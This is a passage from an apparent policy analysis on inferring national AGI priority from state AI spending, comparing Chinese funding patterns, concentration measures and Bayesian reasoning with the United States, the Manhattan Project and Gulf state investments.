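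The CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending because it had learned that the weapons it already knew about cost far more roubles than its analysts had assumed, so its estimate of Soviet military strength hardly changed. But the revision changed the picture of Soviet priorities, because the leadership was evidently willing to give up much more of the economy for defence. It also showed that the arms industry was less efficient than the CIA had thought.

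The same could happen with Chinese AI. Suppose analysts know a state-funded cluster has 50,000 Chinese-made chips and assume it cost 5 billion yuan. If they then learn it cost 10 billion, they should double their estimate of the spending but keep their estimate of its computing power the same. They should also conclude that the state values the cluster more than they thought, provided the officials who approved it knew the price.

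China's defence budget is the subject of a similar dispute. The official figure for 2025 is $246 billion, and the leading outside estimates are 30 to 40% higher, or about $320 to 344 billion. ChinaPower also cites a study that puts the total at around $471 billion after adjusting for purchasing power. If the leading estimates are right about what the budget omits, spending left out of the budget accounts for less than half of the gap between $246 billion and $471 billion, and the rest comes mainly from the purchasing-power adjustment.

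Some official totals can be corrected using only public data. China's official deficit for 2025 was about 4% of GDP, but ChinaPower calculated 9.6% from the government's own figures by combining all the published budgets except social insurance and removing transfers between them. Analysts of AI spending should likewise remove known overlaps and settle definitions before they attribute any remaining discrepancy to secrecy.

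### Reporting a figure

Anyone who reports a figure for state AI spending should label it with its stage, period, overlap and range. The stage shows how far the money has moved from target to investment, or whether the figure counts only the subsidy. The period is the years the figure covers. The overlap lists any other figures that include the same money. The range gives a low and a high value, with the reason for the difference.

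| Figure | Stage | Period | Overlap | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National AI fund's investments | Invested | January 2025 to October 2026 | All but a sliver is inside the Big Fund's third phase | 5.4 to about 13 billion yuan, depending on the undisclosed Moonshot stake |
| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund | Central capital | Ten years of investing | Regional funds and sub-funds contain the same money | 100 billion yuan from the centre, up to 1 trillion if others join |
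| All industrial policy | Subsidy cost | One year, 2019 | Known overlaps in tax relief removed | 1.7 to 4.9% of GDP, depending on assumptions |

Written as a sentence, the first row might read, "By October 2026, the National AI fund had invested at least 5.4 billion yuan, and perhaps 13 billion, nearly all of it from the Big Fund."

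## Concentrated or dispersed funding

Chinese state spending of 140 to 400 billion yuan a year on AI could pay for one very large AGI program or for thousands of small projects. An analyst has to know how the state divides the money to tell which it is funding.

In a single national AGI effort, one authority would likely direct a large share of new money to a few recipients, who would spend it on training frontier models. An analyst needs evidence on who allocates the money, how concentrated it is, and what it is spent on. A few recipients might get most of the money but make phone chips. Several state investors might each buy into the same laboratory without a common plan. One ministry might control a large budget but spend it on hospital software.

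The spending also has to be recent to be good evidence of AGI priority, because older spending reflects older ideas about AI. Singer and Sheehan write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that between 2017 and early 2020 Chinese leaders understood AI mainly through particular applications, such as surveillance and speech recognition. Whether they concentrated or dispersed funding in those years is therefore weak evidence of how much they want AGI now.

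### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest recipient's share of the total. It ignores everyone else, so economists often add the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one recipient's share, written as a fraction. The index is 1 if a single recipient gets everything and close to 0 if thousands get equal amounts.

| Division of the money | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
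| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten equal recipients | 10% | 10 × 0.10² = 0.10 |
| One with 80%, nine sharing the rest equally | 80% | 0.80² + 9 × 0.022² ≈ 0.64 |

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally funded recipients that would produce the same concentration. The result is ten for the first row and about 1.6 for the second, although both rows have ten recipients.

The index always lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself, so the largest share is enough to give a range when other records are incomplete. In McFaul and colleagues' count of Chinese military AI awards, for example, the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 of 2,857 contracts, or 3.2%. If no other organization won more, the index for the number of contracts is at most 0.032, however the other contracts were divided.

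State investors put about 29 billion yuan into DeepSeek in 2026. If the state spent about as much on AI that year as it probably did in 2025, DeepSeek received roughly 7 to 21% of the total. That is a large share for one company, but the money came from several state investors, and there is no sign that one authority allocated it.

### How far each observation should move a belief

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that China is running a directed AGI program.

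The government then announces a new AI fund. The analyst thinks such an announcement had a probability of 0.95 if there is a directed program and 0.80 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19:

1/9 × 1.19 ≈ 0.13, which is a probability of about 12%

Now suppose that half of the central government's AI money turns out to be going to one laboratory. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.50 under a directed program and 0.05 otherwise, so the ratio is 10:

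1/9 × 10 ≈ 1.11, which is a probability of about 53%

| Observation | If there is a program | If there isn't | Ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new AI fund | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 12% |
| No AI fund at all | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Half of central AI money to one laboratory | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |
| No such concentration | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 6% |

Given these numbers, the analyst would have learned more from finding no AI funds than from finding another one. Not finding a dominant laboratory is also evidence against a program, but only moderate evidence, because the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a real program would spread its money or use some other route.

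Secrecy weakens that evidence further. If a program that concentrated its money hid the fact half the time, the analyst would have only a 0.25 probability of seeing the concentration. Not seeing it would then lower the analyst's belief from 10% to about 8%.

The 53% estimate depends heavily on the assumed 0.05 probability of seeing concentrated funding without a directed program. A government that merely wanted a national champion might also concentrate its funding in one laboratory. If that possibility raised the probability to 0.20, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2.5 and the estimate to about 22%. An analyst should therefore spend more effort on explanations other than a directed program than on measuring the payment exactly.

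### The 2 trillion yuan network

The largest effort that might count as concentrated is a proposed national network of data centres. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the planning commission and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on it over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centres. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The government wants to connect the scattered sites into one network by 2028.

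Bloomberg's account comes from unnamed people, who said the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change. Reuters and *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) repeated that account, so they don't independently confirm it.

If spread evenly, the plan would cost 400 billion yuan a year, as much as the highest estimate of total state AI spending in 2025. That yearly amount is less than ByteDance alone was considering spending in 2026.

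Parts of the plan resemble a directed program, since one commission is in charge of the design and a few state companies would run most of the sites. But the intended uses look much more like industrial policy. Bloomberg writes that the network would help spread AI through public services such as healthcare, transport and city management. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects it to give manufacturers, banks and logistics companies cheaper computing. He also expects it to speed up the development of new models, so frontier laboratories would be among the many customers that benefit.

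The target for domestic hardware and Beijing's call for ByteDance to buy Chinese chips both suggest that speed isn't the government's main concern. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, but by June shipments had not begun, which Bloomberg takes as a sign that Beijing is growing more confident in Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* warns that limited domestic chip production could delay the network beyond 2028.

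### Competing figures and an unfinished plan

The 2 trillion yuan may not be new. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials projected about that much investment over five years in January 2025, when three agencies published guidelines for national data infrastructure. If it is the same money, the June report should have changed estimates of Beijing's aims very little. But the 2025 figure was a projection of total investment, while Bloomberg's sources describe money that would come mainly from government bonds and state funds and would not include Alibaba's and Tencent's spending. The two figures may match by coincidence, or officials may have turned an old projection into a spending plan.

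On 31 July the planning commission's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, gave a larger figure. He expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises (Xinhua, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026). Liu's *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026) attributes the estimate to unnamed institutions.

The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) cites an estimate by the brokerage China Securities that Beijing's "six networks" of infrastructure, which include computing, will together cost more than 26 trillion yuan.

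| Figure | Source | What it covers | Who would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 trillion yuan | Officials, January 2025 | Data infrastructure over five years | Not broken down |
| 2 trillion yuan | Bloomberg's sources, June 2026 | Data centres, without private companies' own spending | Mainly government bonds and state funds |
| At least 5 trillion yuan | The same sources | The data-centre plan with the power grid added | Not broken down |
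| 4 trillion yuan | Planning commission, July 2026 | Computing networks, 2026–2030 | Mainly enterprises |
| 26 trillion yuan | China Securities | All six networks | Bonds, policy banks and companies |

Bloomberg and the commission differ on who will pay, though perhaps less than it seems. China Mobile is also an enterprise, and CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026) lists the three state telecoms operators among the companies now investing. China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026, 6.5 billion more than a year earlier. Bloomberg's 2 trillion could therefore be the state's part of the commission's 4 trillion, with much of it passing through the operators. No official seems to have confirmed this.

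The plan was still unfinished in the autumn. Liu reports that the commission was preparing a separate plan for each of the six networks. In October the Party's cyberspace commission issued a national plan that called for faster work on the computing network, but Yicai's summary gives no sum or recipients. In late November three agencies published a plan for the telecoms network, another of the six. Yicai reports that it calls for computing centres at national hubs, in regions and close to users, and for a single national platform to monitor computing and direct work to it. As of early December 2026, no budget or list of recipients for the computing network itself appears to be public.

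The other five networks also make it harder to treat the computing network as an AGI program. Jiang expects China to invest about 5 trillion yuan in underground pipes over the same five years, more than in computing. Xinhua describes the six networks as part of an effort to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, so a government with no interest in AGI could easily have approved them all.

### One network, many users

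A state can concentrate its computing among a few operators without dedicating it to AGI. In the hypothetical example below, three operators receive all the construction money, and the analyst then looks at who uses the finished machines.

| What the analyst measures | Division | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction money | Three operators with 45, 35 and 20% | 45% | 0.37 |
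| Computing time, shared network | 1,000 equal users | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Computing time, dedicated network | One laboratory with 80%, 1,000 users sharing the rest | 80% | 0.64 |

Construction spending looks the same whether the computing network serves a thousand customers or mostly one. To judge whether funding is concentrated, analysts therefore have to trace the money to the final user and count hours of chip time as well as yuan.

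Official figures on users suggest a shared network. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that the national computing platform has more than 10,000 business users and offers over 300 large models. Construction is also dispersed. CCTV counts more than 150 AI computing and data-centre projects worth at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026. In August, Inner Mongolia signed 13 computing projects worth 136 billion yuan.

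One site does have the scale of a frontier cluster. In July the supercomputer maker Sugon announced a system of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, which CCTV News' *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026) places in the central city of Zhengzhou. ChinaTalk's Skeptic argued in early 2025 that nobody in China was building clusters that large, but that is no longer true. It is less clear how many of the chips were in use. According to Liu, Jiang said three weeks after the launch that 60,000 were running there.

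Sugon designed the Zhengzhou machine for high-precision scientific calculation as well as for training and running AI models, Xinhua reports, and is building a second one with a Beijing institute for AI in science. CCTV News says the first machine supports more than 300 computing tasks in 26 fields, including new materials and drugs. If those tasks shared 100,000 chips equally, each would have about 330. But a laboratory could still book most of the machine for three months, and the construction budget would not show this.

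Another new cluster is aimed more directly at frontier models. China Telecom has opened a site in the Guangdong region with at least 10,000 Chinese chips, and one of its managers told CCTV News that the site could cut the training time for a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months. DeepSeek and Moonshot had already released models of roughly that size by then, so the cluster would do more to help developers keep up with the best Chinese models than to help one of them get ahead.

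Shares also don't show absolute size. China Daily describes a layout of eight hubs and ten national clusters. If the ten clusters divided 2 trillion yuan equally, the index would be only 0.10, but each would receive 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion). Any one of them might then be large enough to train a frontier model. A low index therefore doesn't rule out a serious AGI effort by a rich state.

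The network may also make it easier to concentrate computing later. More than 60% of China's computing capacity is already under unified monitoring, according to CCTV News, and the planned platform would direct work between sites. Being able to monitor a private company's chips does not mean officials can commandeer them, and distant sites are poorly suited to training one model together. But officials who know where the spare capacity is could move a favoured laboratory's work there much faster than they could build a new cluster. A rise in one laboratory's share of the network's chip-hours from 2% to 40% within a few months would be much better evidence of a directed program than the announcement of the network.

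### The dispute over what the pattern means

Johnson sees AGI as central to Beijing's strategy, while American Affairs emphasises the spread of AI through the economy. Both rely on the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025. Johnson argues that by making AI agents and large models the basis of an "intelligent economy", the plan effectively turned applied AGI into a national benchmark, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. American Affairs notes that the plan's targets are for adoption, which should reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, with AI deeply integrated into six areas of the economy and society. The plan doesn't mention the United States or competition.

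American Affairs' interpretation is the better guide to where money will go. Officials whose superiors judge them on adoption will fund adoption, and a hospital or factory can meet the adoption target with existing models.

Johnson's case is stronger on officials' attention to AGI. In April 2025, Shanghai announced an AGI program that covered embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The program shows that AGI was a recognised policy aim in a major city, but also how broadly officials use the term. Funding split among five research directions would not look much like a race to build one system.

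The two voices in ChinaTalk's debate have a similar disagreement about money. The Believer points out that Bank of China prioritised computing centres in the eight national hubs in its trillion-yuan pledge, which suggests centralised computing. The Skeptic replies that the pledge also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. Since then, the state has built larger computing sites in the network than the Skeptic expected, but has opened them to a wider range of users than the Believer's argument requires.

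Official statements in 2026 still combine both aims. Securities Times' *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026) reports that at the July press conference Jiang listed research on the training and efficiency of large models first and test centres for applications second. That order is consistent with Johnson's view that frontier research and adoption support each other. But Jiang also warned against a headlong rush into computing, and said supply should match demand and costs should stay under control. A government in a race would have more reason to risk overbuilding than underbuilding.

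Johnson and American Affairs disagree mainly about what Beijing would give up for AGI. American Affairs doesn't claim that Chinese leaders dismiss AGI, and it reports new signs that officials take superintelligence seriously. If Johnson is right, the state will protect frontier training when laboratories and ordinary users compete for the same chips. The 2026 computing shortage gave officials a chance to do this, but there is no public sign that they moved chips to the laboratories from elsewhere. This supports American Affairs only modestly, because officials could have arranged such transfers privately.

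On balance, the funding pattern supports those who emphasise adoption. Johnson's documents are good evidence that Chinese officials want AGI, but he cites few spending figures, and the figures available don't show officials sacrificing much else to get it sooner. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would reconsider its view if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources while changing their public tone. The network centralises the planning of computing, but the tone in July was still cautious about overbuilding.

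### False alarms

The test can give a false alarm if the concentrated money goes to chips. Suppose the state sends 80% of its new AI money to one chipmaker and divides the rest equally among nine other companies. The index is 0.64, the same as if the 80% had gone to a laboratory. But the chipmaker may have many kinds of customer, so the payment would be strong evidence of an AGI priority only if the chipmaker had to reserve its output for one laboratory.

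Small samples cause false alarms too. When a new fund has made one investment, its largest share is 100% and its index is 1, even if it goes on to back a hundred companies. Missing prices, such as those in the National AI fund's records, can have a similar effect. An analyst should wait for several years of records, or at least check whether the result depends on a single deal.

An analyst can look at the terms of the investments to distinguish a directed program from state investors who want shares in the same popular company. Investors who believe in a company usually pay what others pay and can hold back if the price is too high, while those acting on an instruction are more likely to accept a bad price or to sell other holdings quickly to raise the money.

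### Programs the test would miss

A state might fund several competing teams because nobody knows which approach will work. If it gave five laboratories 20% of the funding each, the largest share would be 20% and the concentration index would be 0.20, even if one office had ordered all five to train frontier models.

The Manhattan Project did something similar. It cost about $1.9 billion to the end of 1945, and a large part of that went to competing ways of producing material for a bomb:

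| Part of the project | Share of spending |
| --- | --- |
| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 27% |
| Electromagnetic separation plant, Oak Ridge | 25% |
| Plutonium production, Hanford | 21% |
| Bomb laboratory, Los Alamos | 4% |
| Everything else | 23% |

The index is only about 0.19 when calculated by plant and smaller budget items. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, received 4% of the money, so an analyst who expected it to receive most of the funding would have been badly misled. The payments must be grouped by purpose and by the office in control to show that the project was a single program that spent everything on one goal.

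State funding for a computing cluster, a power station and a chip order may go to three different companies and still serve one AI laboratory. Analysts should therefore calculate concentration twice, once by recipient and once by the final use of the money. Low concentration by recipient and high concentration by use would suggest a directed program with several contractors.

Neither calculation helps if the program is hidden inside ordinary budget lines, as the Manhattan Project was. The army paid for it from broad War Department appropriations, under headings such as "expediting production". In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, began asking about one of the project's plants. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to stop, and he did. In 1944 Stimson and his colleagues briefed a few leaders of each house of Congress, who helped get the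 money approved without telling most other members what it was for.

A foreign analyst with a copy of the American budget during the Second World War would have seen the Manhattan Project only as some extra military construction. The project cost less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war, so even a good estimate of total war spending would not have revealed it.

China could hide a program of that relative size in its accounts. One percent of the central government's planned direct spending for 2026 is about 45 billion yuan, roughly the increase in the unexplained part of the science budget that year. But Tencent recorded 81 billion yuan of capital expenditure in a single quarter of 2026, so a secret program with 45 billion a year would have far less to spend than the country's leading companies. To overtake them, it would probably have to use their computers or buy several times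 as many chips, and either would be harder to hide than a budget line.

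## The same test applied to the United States and the Gulf states

The United States is a useful check on this test because outsiders already know roughly what is happening there. Private companies, some of which openly seek AGI, build the most capable models, and the government publishes detailed accounts. If the test gives the wrong result for the United States, analysts should be wary of using it on China.

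Suppose an analyst in Beijing tried to judge how highly the United States prioritizes AGI from its public spending alone. The analyst is hypothetical because it is unclear how Chinese officials and scholars have read American AI spending. Real analysts can also read company filings, so they may well avoid the mistakes described below.

### Federal research spending

Unlike China, the United States publishes a total for government AI research. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report to Congress, has one set of tables for programs that are mainly about AI and another for AI work inside other programs. Adding them gives these totals, in billions of dollars:

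| Fiscal year | Mainly AI | AI within other programs | Total | Total without the Pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, actual | 2.24 | 1.67 | 3.91 | 3.11 |
| 2025, estimated | 2.36 | 1.83 | 4.19 | 3.34 |
| 2026, requested | 1.83 | 0.99 | 2.82 | 2.19 |

The analyst would probably conclude that Washington was losing interest in AI, since the 2026 request is a third lower than estimated spending in 2025. That comparison exaggerates the fall because, as the council notes, agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority areas. The council's report came out in May 2026 but uses the president's request from a year earlier, not the amounts that Congress approved.

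The money is also spread widely. The National Institutes of Health is the largest funder in the 2026 request, with just over a quarter of the total. This spending looks like a government helping doctors and scientists use AI rather than racing to AGI.

Recorded Future estimated in 2025, with low confidence, that China's central government spends roughly as much on AI research as American civilian agencies do. It also found that private investment in American AI companies far exceeds private investment in Chinese ones, so comparing government research budgets alone would miss a large difference in funding.

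The council says that federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments". A government that avoids duplicating companies' work will have little frontier training in its budget, however much it wants those companies to succeed. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that private capital can't replace federal research money, so the cuts could still do damage.

### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

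An analyst who read the military budget request instead might have reached the opposite conclusion. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). That is 16 times the entire federal request for AI research in 2026. The plan would replace scattered computing clusters with a system built around government-owned infrastructure, including a "strategic training core". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* notes that the program had received no money in the previous two years. A new request of this size from one department, partly for training models, is close to what a directed program should look like.

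By early December 2026, Congress had approved none of this money. The Pentagon had requested it as part of a $350 billion package that needs a bill separate from the annual budget. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel thought Congress was "out of time" for it, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the package, about a fifth, into the annual budget. It is unclear whether any of that is for AI infrastructure.

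The stated uses also weaken the case for an AGI program. The Pentagon complains that its existing clusters are inefficient and expensive, and it wants computing centres near its regional commands and portable ones for use in the field. A military that only wanted to run existing models would also want most of these things. MeriTalk describes the $46 billion as funding for a multi-year effort, so comparing it with annual spending exaggerates its size.

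Two other requests could inflate an estimate of American AI spending:

- The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times its 2026 budget. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of this was in the base budget, and that the group had essentially absorbed an earlier drone program. Much of the request is for buying drones, supplying them and defending bases against them.
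- The Pentagon's lending office asked for $20 billion to support loans under $200 billion of lending authority. As with Chinese relending, the larger number is not the cost to the state. The loans are for defence industries in general.

The Pentagon also wants $1 billion for an investment fund similar to China's state funds. It would invest in AI hardware as well as minerals, energy, logistics and other fields. After the first year, asset sales and investment returns are supposed to finance it, so it could keep investing without appearing as a new request in later budgets.

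A Pentagon budget request is weaker evidence than a budget Beijing has adopted, because Congress often rewrites the president's budget, while China's legislature approves the government's with few changes. The $46 billion request shows what the Pentagon wants, but an analyst who treated it as national policy in April would have been badly wrong by December.

### New, renamed and private money

The Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, is the civilian program most likely to mislead a foreign reader. Its launch in November 2025 drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project. The program's goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

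Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Much of the government money may not be new. In *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, IFP examined the Energy Department's first $320 million of awards and a $294 million competition, and found that most of the money came from the department's regular budget and work it already funded.

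Genesis's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the program. But the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* makes AI a primary focus of its Office of Science and would cut the office's budget by $1.1 billion, or 13%. If Congress approved the cut and Genesis kept growing, other research would have to shrink.

| Announced sum | Kind of money | Position in early December 2026 |
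| --- | --- | --- |
| Over $5 billion for Genesis from agencies | Public, partly from existing budgets | Pledged |
| $2.5 billion for Genesis from companies | Private, largely in kind | Pledged |
| $1.2 billion for an Energy Department AI and quantum office | New public money | Both chambers rejected the request |
| $467.8 million for Genesis-related work | Public, a ceiling that may include existing work | In a Senate draft |
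| $46 billion for military AI infrastructure | New public money | Requested, not approved |
| $8.9 billion for shares in Intel | Public, from earlier chip awards | Agreed in August 2025 |

The amounts in the table add up to about $64 billion, but Congress has refused or not approved more than $47 billion of that. FedScoop reported that the $1.2 billion Congress refused would have paid for several AI supercomputers.

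The US government's Intel shares are a good example of existing funding under a new name. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion to support chip factories in the United States, and Intel won one of the largest awards. In August 2025 the government agreed to take almost 10% of the company in return for $5.7 billion in grants it had not yet paid and $3.2 billion from a related program for secure military chips. Adding the shares to the awards would therefore count the same money twice. The deal resembles a Big Fund investment and is equally poor evidence of an AGI program.

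Official labels are no more reliable in Washington than in Beijing. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) described 18 awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The awards belong to a portfolio of 297 research projects. The department chose 278 of these in July from more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). If the $294 million competition paid for all 297, the average would be about $1 million each, which would not buy much frontier training. A Chinese analyst searching for the department's term could still easily report that the American government had begun to fund superintelligence.

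### What the public accounts leave out

In November 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had disclosed in a securities filing about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, but he means systems at least as capable.

Even if Anthropic spread the $895 billion over ten years, it would spend an average of about $90 billion a year, more than 20 times what the federal government spent on AI research in 2025. Other companies will build many of the data centres that Anthropic has promised to pay for, so adding its commitments to those companies' capital expenditure would count some of the same machines twice.

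A test based only on budgets would miss most of the American effort. Federal spending on AI research in 2025 was less than 1% of the $725 billion that four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026, although some of that investment has nothing to do with AI. The analyst in Beijing would probably conclude that the American government was not running a directed AGI program, which seems to be correct, but it would be wrong to infer from this that the United States was not racing towards AGI.

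The American government can also help companies in ways that cost it little, such as the faster permits for data centres and power supply mentioned in the council's report. A permit that lets a company open a large cluster a year earlier may be worth more to the company than a research grant, but it hardly appears in a budget.

The United States leads in frontier AI with little public money, so China's modest state funding of frontier laboratories is only weak evidence against a national race.

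### Concentrated money in the Gulf

In Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, by contrast, a few people close to the rulers control very large sums, and much of the money for AI goes through a handful of companies.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded in 2024 by the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42, has invested in OpenAI and xAI and is a partner in Stargate. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched the AI company Humain in 2025, chaired by the crown prince. Humain is building data centres and developing Arabic language models, and has also invested in xAI.

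By the usual measures of concentration, the Gulf states' AI spending looks more like a directed program than China's does. But those measures don't distinguish investment in OpenAI from funding for a national laboratory. A minority stake in an American company gives Abu Dhabi a share of the profits and perhaps some influence, while the researchers and most of the models stay under American control. Data centres in the Gulf may also serve mainly foreign customers, and they depend on American permission to import the best chips.

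Gulf rulers have many other reasons to invest, including a wish to earn money from something besides oil. They may still care a great deal about AGI. A small, rich country with few AI researchers might sensibly decide that buying into a foreign laboratory was its best chance of benefiting from AGI. The foreign stakes are therefore weak evidence about how much these governments value AGI, but they count against the idea that the money is funding national programs. Spending on domestic laboratories, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, would be more informative.

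Gulf investment also makes it harder to compare countries by the source of their funding. When MGX invests in OpenAI, Abu Dhabi's public money pays for American research. An analyst who counted that money toward the United Arab Emirates' effort would overstate that effort and understate the American one.

### Indicators that work in all three settings

An analyst who ranked the three by the state's share of AI investment would put the Gulf states first and the United States last, almost the reverse of their order in frontier AI. That share mainly reflects how each country finances technology. Some other indicators depend less on this:

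| Indicator | Useful in all three? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who uses the largest clusters, and for what | Yes | Training a frontier model takes many chips, whoever pays for them |
| A government moving scarce chips to one laboratory | Yes | Other users lose out, so the choice reveals a priority |
| Deals that make no commercial sense | Mostly | Gulf funds may also overpay for diplomatic reasons |
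| Size of state AI funds | No | American companies raise most of their money privately |
| Concentration among recipients | No | Gulf states route most large investments through a few companies |
| Budget requests | No | Congress may refuse them |
| Words such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" | No | Officials attach them to ordinary research |

The indicators that work in every country are the hardest to find in financial records, and American companies can keep much of the relevant information private.

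If Congress ever funded the Pentagon's proposed training core, a Chinese analyst would have good reason to suspect a directed program only if one laboratory got most of the machines to train a new frontier model.
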